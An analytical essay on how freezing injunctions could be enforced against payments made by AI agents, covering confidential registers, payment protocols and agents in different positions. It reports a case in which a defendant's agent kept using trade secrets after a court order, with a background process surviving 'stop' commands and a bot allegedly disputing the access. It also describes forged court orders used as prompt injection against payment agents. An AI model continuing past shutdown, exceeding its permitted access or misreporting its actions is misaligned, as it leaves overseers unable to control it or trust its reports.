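Richter and Kusner's *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* considers an auditor who wants to act on a whistleblower's report, when the company may work out who reported it from the auditor's choice of whom to inspect. The paper proves that if a report can change the chance of any outcome by at most a fixed amount, randomising the choice can improve on purely random audits by no more than that amount. The same limit applies to payments. If an order may raise the chance of a refusal by no more than 5 percentage points, the system will stop at most 5 more of every 100 frozen payments than random refusals would.

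A refusal reveals nothing if it depends only on facts that the customer already knows. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) developed this idea for databases that refuse to answer questions about private information. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have different salaries and a database has revealed that the highest is £90,000. Someone then asks for the higher of Ann's and Ben's salaries. If that is below £90,000, the answer would reveal that Cara earns £90,000. But if the database refuses only in that case, the refusal also reveals her salary. It should therefore refuse the question whoever earns the most.

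A firm could hold every transfer above £250,000 for a day, whether or not there is an order. The hold would not reveal whether an order exists, and it would give the applicant or the court a day to serve the firm with one. Innocent customers would also have to wait, and a respondent could avoid the hold by sending smaller amounts.

### Access rules for a confidential register

Cryptography cannot stop a permitted user from searching for the respondent, so a confidential register would also need rules about who may search and when. Some of these rules would cause firms to miss orders.

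The court could let only approved, regulated firms search the register and forbid them to reveal searches or results, much as section 314(a) and Sisbajud restrict who receives names. The ban would discourage employees from warning the respondent, but it would not hide a stopped payment. Firms without access, such as a foreign exchange or a small payments company, would also be unable to find orders against their customers. A respondent who owned an approved firm could use it to search for orders against themselves, which would defeat the rule.

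The system could require a firm to submit a signed payment instruction as proof of a pending transaction before it got an answer, so an employee could not search for strangers out of curiosity. The respondent could still create a genuine payment to test the system. A minimum amount would make tests more expensive, but the system would then miss an order if the respondent split £400,000 into 50 payments of £8,000. It would also miss orders when the respondent paid from a cousin's account, since the instruction would carry the cousin's name.

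Proofs can also leak information. Project Mandala, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), tested a system that produces proof of compliance with rules such as sanctions screening before it releases a cross-border payment. If the checks included secret freezing injunctions, a missing proof could alert everyone involved in the payment to a possible injunction.

**Rate limits** can stop someone from copying the register by searching for every possible name, but only if they work in practice. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, checked more than 100 million phone numbers an hour from a single university server and confirmed 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts. They had expected the company to block them quickly, but it did not. WhatsApp has since fixed the problem.

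Hagen and colleagues propose treating new numbers differently from ones that a user has checked before. A register could similarly let a bank recheck its existing customers every day but add only, say, 6,000 new names. One of their designs can count the changes without storing the names. Such a limit would not stop a respondent, who needs to search only once. It could also cause a legitimate firm to miss an order if the firm ran out of searches on a busy day and sent the remaining payments unchecked.

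If someone warned a respondent about an injunction, an audit log would show who had searched for the respondent's name. The log would itself be sensitive, since a cluster of searches for one person might suggest an injunction. Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2025) designed a way to record every effective read of stored data so that only auditors can find out what other users read. A court could similarly let only a judge open the log. Private information retrieval would make logging searches harder, because the court's server would have no readable query to record.

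Logs make it possible to punish a leak but do not prevent it, and the respondent may have emptied the account by the time anyone opens the log. Logging would also give firms another reason not to search, and the register would miss orders at any firm that chose not to.

**Delayed answers.** If the third firm asked on Wednesday afternoon and the register replied on Thursday, after the solicitors had served the respondent, the answer would no longer tip anyone off. But it would come too late to stop the £400,000 payment unless the firm had held the money overnight. The firm would also have to hold every similar payment, because holding only some would hint at an order.

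The simplest rule is to leave an order off the register until the applicant has served the respondent, but a search on Wednesday afternoon would then miss the £5 million order. A compromise would be to add the order once the applicant had served the banks it knew about. In this case that happened on Tuesday, so the agent would find the order on Wednesday. A refusal might alert the respondent a few hours early, but most of the money would probably be safe by then.

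Different stages of the case need different rules. In the first few days, the court could use private set intersection to find which banks hold the respondent's accounts and serve them itself, so that no bank received an answer it could leak. After serving the respondent, the applicant could enter the order in a register that approved firms could search freely. Like Sisbajud, the matching would still miss firms outside the system, accounts in other people's names and accounts opened later. The court could repeat the matching every night until the respondent is served to catch new accounts, but the respondent could still open and empty an account between runs.

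## What AI agents in different positions can know and do

England has no register of freezing injunctions and no confidential system for querying them, so what an AI agent can find out today depends mostly on who it acts for.

| Whose agent | What it can detect today | Is its operator bound? | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The respondent's | Whatever the respondent gives it, which could be the whole order | Yes, and the respondent can be in contempt once it knows of the order | Pay only what the order permits, and stop older scheduled payments |
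| A served bank's or custodian's | The order, if the bank has recorded it where the agent's payments go through | Yes | Work within a block that it cannot lift, and refer doubtful payments to a person |
| A counterparty's, with no notice | Probably nothing | No | Carry on after its usual checks |
| One that receives an unverified notice during a transaction | A claim that an order exists | Possibly, if the order is genuine | Hold the affected payment briefly while a person checks |

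### The respondent's own agent

Once the respondent in the £5 million case has the order on Wednesday evening, its agent could be better informed than any bank. The agent could use the list of assets that the respondent must give the applicant's lawyers to work out whether a £400,000 payment would leave £5 million in England and Wales. But if nobody tells the agent about the order, it will keep paying invoices.

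Permissions the respondent gave before the injunction are a particular danger. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes AP2, an open standard created by Google, in which a user signs a "mandate" setting out what an agent may buy and spend. One mandate can allow 12 monthly payments, so an agent with a mandate from January could still be making payments in June, after a judge has frozen the money. The respondent should cancel mandates like this and sign narrower ones. AP2 can already limit an agent to one payment a week of up to a fixed amount, such as £1,500, which would suit an allowance for living expenses.

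A recent American case shows why telling an agent to stop may not be enough. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, sued a former employee, Benjamin Brown, and his new company, Signyl, in a federal court in California, alleging that he had used its trade secrets to build a competitor. Capconvert soon obtained a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction, barring the defendants from using its information or any AI agents "developed, trained, or prompted" with it.

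Brown admitted that his agents had kept using Capconvert's information after the order. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), he said he had told the agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS" (scheduled tasks), and he blamed the later activity on a "background process remaining alive". On 28 July 2026 a magistrate judge found that the defendants had violated the order, and that the distinction between Brown's acts and his agent's "rings hollow". Brown also argued that he was only a layperson. This did not persuade the judge, because nothing suggested that he had asked a technical expert whether his method of complying would work.

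Brown had apparently tried firm instructions before. *A bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a document from the case that seems to be a prompt for an AI agent. The document called the ban on opening Capconvert's files "the most important rule you have" and said the agent had broken it on 26 February. Another bot allegedly disputed that the access had happened. An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of whether it followed a rule, and a prompt is a weak way to enforce one. Removing the agent's access to the files would have been more reliable, and the access logs could have shown whether the removal worked.

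The ruling concerned a party to the case and trade secrets, so it does not decide when a bank is liable for its AI agent or how a freezing injunction applies to an agent. The order in that case expressly mentioned AI agents and barred the use of certain ones, whereas a freezing injunction restricts what happens to assets. Still, English freezing injunctions have traditionally forbidden respondents to act through others, and an English judge would probably have little sympathy for a respondent who blamed a background process. A respondent who receives an order should cut off the agent's access to its accounts, cancel scheduled payments, and check the bank's records to confirm that the payments have stopped. The respondent can then restore the agent's access within the limits of the order.

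### An agent inside a bank that has been served

A served bank does not have to detect the injunction, because the applicant's solicitors have sent it the order. But it still has to turn a document in its legal department into a restriction that applies to every payment, whether a customer, an employee or an AI agent starts the payment.

The two transfers at Barclays in 2001 give an idea of how fast this has to happen. The bank made each one about two hours or slightly more after Customs had faxed the order. If staff had blocked all outgoing payments within an hour and studied the terms afterwards, both transfers would have failed. An agent could help a bank to do the same now:

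1. It monitors the addresses where the bank receives legal documents, records when each one arrived, and alerts the legal team to anything that looks like a court order.
2. It finds the customer's accounts, and an employee confirms the match and places a temporary block on them.
3. A lawyer reads the order and enters its terms: the maximum sum, the exceptions, the territory and the next date to check.
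4. The payment system applies those terms immediately before any money leaves. This covers standing orders, payments already in a queue, and automatic retries of payments that failed earlier.

A complete block can delay lawful payments, including wages, so step 3 should take hours at most. The last step matters because an agent that read the customer's record at 9 a.m. would otherwise miss a block that staff added at noon.

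The block belongs in the payment system, because an agent can overlook or misread a note in its prompt or the customer's file. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* similarly requires validation to happen in deterministic code, even where an AI model handles the rest of the job. A bank should also not give the agent permission to lift a block. Then, if a respondent wrote "court has discharged the order, please release" in a payment reference, the block would stay in place even if the agent believed the message.

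Once a lawyer has entered the terms, the payment system can replace the complete block with a limit. For an order that covers only England and Wales, the bank can calculate it like this:

Amount available = balance − maximum sum − payments approved but not yet sent

Suppose the respondent has £5.3 million at the bank, free of any security, and no payments are pending. The amount available is £300,000. The agent can approve a payment of £200,000, which leaves £100,000, but it should refer the £400,000 payment to a person.

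The third term in the formula prevents a mistake that several agents could make together. If two agents each saw the £5.3 million balance and approved a £200,000 payment, the balance would fall to £4.9 million, which is too low, although either payment alone would have been fine. The bank's system therefore has to deduct each payment when an agent approves it, before the money moves.

If the balance is below £5 million, the amount available is negative, but a payment may still be lawful if the customer has other assets or an exception applies. The system could automatically allow the fixed weekly sum for living expenses and keep a running total. Payments to lawyers and suppliers need more judgement. An agent could collect the invoice, the customer's past payments to the same supplier and any written consent from the applicant's lawyers. An employee should then decide and record the reasons,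 because a wrong decision could put the bank in contempt or stop a solvent company from paying its staff.

The order in the £5 million case lasts until the return date, when the judge may extend it. A day or two before that date, the software should remind an employee to ask the applicant's solicitors to report the outcome as soon as the hearing ends. Only an employee who has seen the outcome should lift the block or change the terms. If the software lifted the block automatically at midnight, the respondent might empty the account before the new order reached the bank, but if the block stayed in place indefinitely, the bank could be refusing lawful payments months after the case had ended.

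Different agents at the bank need different information. The agent that prepares payments only needs to know that it must refer some of them to the legal team. On Tuesday the respondent does not know about the order, so the agent that answers customers' questions should see a neutral status, such as "under review", and should pass the conversation to an employee if the customer asks why.

### A counterparty's agent with no notice

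Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent sells the respondent £400,000 of goods on Wednesday. The wholesaler has not heard about the freezing order and is not bound by it. The agent would probably find nothing in public records, and it can go ahead with the sale as long as the wholesaler monitors an address where it can receive court orders and can stop the agent if one arrives.

The systems that agents use to pay each other are not designed to reveal a freezing injunction either. AP2 mainly lets a seller and the payment firms verify that a user authorised a purchase. Its payment mandates can limit the payee, payment method, amount, total budget, date and how often the agent may pay. They can also carry unspecified "risk data". AP2 leaves other systems to decide which agents to trust. Neither the core specification nor the list of limits on mandates includes a sanctions check or a way to record a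 court restraint.

Developers can add new kinds of limits to AP2, so someone could write one for freezing injunctions. A firm that did not recognise the new limit would have to treat it as failed, which is the safer default. But the user signs the mandate, and a respondent who wanted to evade the order would leave the limit out. A bank served with the order is better placed to stop the payment, because under AP2 the card issuer still decides whether to approve it and could decline even if the mandate did not mention the order.

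x402 is an open standard for paying for web services, mostly with crypto tokens. A service called a facilitator checks that:

- the payer's signature is valid;
- the payer has enough tokens;
- the payment is large enough;
- it is within its time limit;
- it matches what the seller asked for; and
- a simulated transfer succeeds.

The core specification does not require a sanctions or identity check and has no field for a court restraint. The simulation should still detect one kind of freeze: if a stablecoin's issuer has blocked the payer's address, the simulated transfer should fail, though the agent would not learn why.

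Some facilitators add their own checks. Coinbase screens for addresses that are under US sanctions or appear high-risk, but its description of the service does not mention court orders. Figment, which runs another facilitator, rejects a payment if either address fails its compliance screening or if the screening service is unavailable. These checks start from a wallet address, whereas a freezing injunction usually names a person. Cloudflare says that using a facilitator is optional and that the payer needs only a crypto wallet, so some x402 payments may go through without any screening.

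*Categorical Compliance Screening Receipt Format for Agentic-Payment Flows* (Hopley, 2026) proposed a standard record of the result when a firm screens an agent's payment. The draft, which expired on 27 November 2026, defines three results. ALLOW clears the payment, REFER flags it for further checks and may mean that the firm must report suspicious activity, and DENY refuses it under sanctions or money-laundering rules. None of these would fit well if a firm stopped a payment because of a freezing injunction. DENY would give the wrong reason, and REFER could suggest that the customer was suspected of a crime when the case was an ordinary debt dispute. A fourth result, such as "legal hold", would be more accurate, but anyone who saw it could infer that there was an injunction.

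The card networks' schemes concentrate on who the agent is and what its user wants. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* explain how a seller can check an agent's digital signature to confirm that the agent is genuine and trusted. Visa vets agents before giving them a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* introduces an open specification for proving what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. These schemes are useful protections against fraud, but a correctly identified respondent can still sincerely authorise a payment that a court has forbidden.

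### Whether agents should have to look for orders

Some legal scholars want companies to build AI agents that obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents able to do an expert's computer work could also do things that would be illegal if a person did them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that agents with government power should obey the law even when told not to. On this view, the respondent's own agent should refuse an instruction to send £400,000 to a cousin in breach of the order.

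In an online discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay on the idea, a critic asked whether it would be better to design AI around what people want. Freezing injunctions show how that differs from designing AI to follow the law, because the respondent may very much want to move the money, which the order is meant to prevent.

*Law-Following AI 1* defines a law-abiding agent as one that treats the laws it follows as applying to it just as they would to a human. A human payments clerk who has heard nothing about a freezing order has no duty to search for one before helping someone move money, so neither would the agent. The essay also leaves open which laws the agent should follow. A duty to search would have to come from a separate decision to expect more of software than of people.

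The argument for expecting more of AI agents is that software can search quickly and cheaply, whereas a clerk who investigated every customer would have no time for other work. If thousands of agents searched, a respondent would find it harder to move money through a firm the applicant had never heard of. There are four main objections.

**Cost.** Coinbase says its facilitator has processed more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million on two blockchains, an average of about 28 cents each. It charges a tenth of a cent per transaction after a free allowance. A one-cent search for court orders would add about 3.6% to the average payment, ten times the facilitator's fee. Searching only before large payments would avoid most of this expense, but respondents could avoid the search by splitting their payments.

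Without a register, an agent would have to rely on court judgments, news reports and social media posts, and most of the people it refused would be free to pay.

Every shop and payments company would have to help enforce orders that private litigants had obtained for their own benefit. Some businesses might refuse to deal with a respondent at all, even for payments the order allows.

**Disclosure to the respondent.** An agent might ask the customer whether a court has frozen their assets, or give the real reason for refusing a payment. That reason could appear in an AP2 payment receipt, which has space for a written explanation of an error and is copied to the payer's agent. A neutral refusal can also leak information.

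The objections about error and cost would weaken if England created an accurate register that agents could search at almost no cost. The other two objections would remain, and the one about disclosure would be the more serious in the first few days of a case. For now, a general duty to look for injunctions would stop many lawful payments and few forbidden ones. It would be more reasonable to require firms to give their agents the information they already have, keep a working address for court orders, and follow up specific warnings.

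O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who support law-following AI, do not claim to have settled these details and call their article "only a first step". Their framework would also give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines this idea critically and compares it with Spanish entities that lack legal personality. Such duties would probably add little to a freezing injunction. A judge cannot imprison an agent, and a fine would presumably fall on the firm that runs it, so courts would still need rules about when the firm is responsible.

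### An unverified notice during a transaction

At two o'clock on Wednesday, the agent at the third firm is preparing the £400,000 payment when it receives an email with a PDF of the £5 million order. The sender could be the applicant's solicitors, a competitor of the respondent or a fraudster. The agent should treat the email as a claim that somebody needs to check.

Treating the email as an instruction would be dangerous, because anyone who could imitate a court order could then control the firm's payments. Such a forgery would be a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an AI model will read. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. A forged order might also include an instruction to transfer the money to a "court account". The standard English freezing injunction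 contains no such instruction to third parties.

Ignoring the email would also be risky, because a firm that has read a genuine order may be bound before it has finished checking. The agent should therefore do the following:

1. Save the email and attachment, and record when they arrived.
2. Hold the £400,000 payment and any similar ones from the same customer, but leave other customers' payments alone.
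3. Alert a named employee who has authority to decide, with a short summary of what the document claims.
4. Avoid using any link, phone number or bank details in the email, and avoid replying to it.
5. Tell the customer only that the payment is taking longer than usual, until the employee approves a fuller explanation.

The employee then checks the order through an independent channel. If the court has a verification website, the employee or the agent can use it, starting from an address the firm already has on file. Otherwise, the employee can call the court and the solicitors named in the order, using numbers from official directories. Court staff may be unwilling to discuss a sealed case with a stranger, but the solicitors are likely to be more helpful because they want the firm to comply. The employee should ask whether the order is genuine, whether it is still in force, and whether the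 parties have agreed any changes.

A short hold can be worthwhile even if the email is probably a forgery. Suppose a day's delay would cost the customer £500, while the applicant could lose the full £400,000 if the order is real and the payment goes out. Paying then has a higher expected cost than waiting if the chance that the order is genuine is above 1 in 800. If the payment is for wages and a day's delay would cost £20,000, the threshold rises to 1 in 20. These figures are invented, and a firm could not estimate the chance precisely, but they suggest that the agent should pass urgent payments to a person sooner instead of holding every payment for the same time.

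Each hold also needs a deadline. Without one, a competitor could stop a company's payments indefinitely by sending a new forgery every morning. If the employee cannot confirm the order by then, a lawyer at the firm should decide whether to pay, keep waiting or ask the court for directions. If the order is genuine, the firm is in the same position as a served bank and needs the same block on the account. If it is a forgery, the firm can release the payment and warn the customer.

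An agent can act on notice of a freezing injunction only if it sees the notice while it can still stop the payment. In the x402 specification's example, the payer signs an authorisation that is valid for 65 seconds, and the facilitator can send it to the blockchain at any time in that period. An agent that opened a notice by email ten seconds after signing might be unable to stop the transfer, so it should check for new legal notices just before signing large payments.
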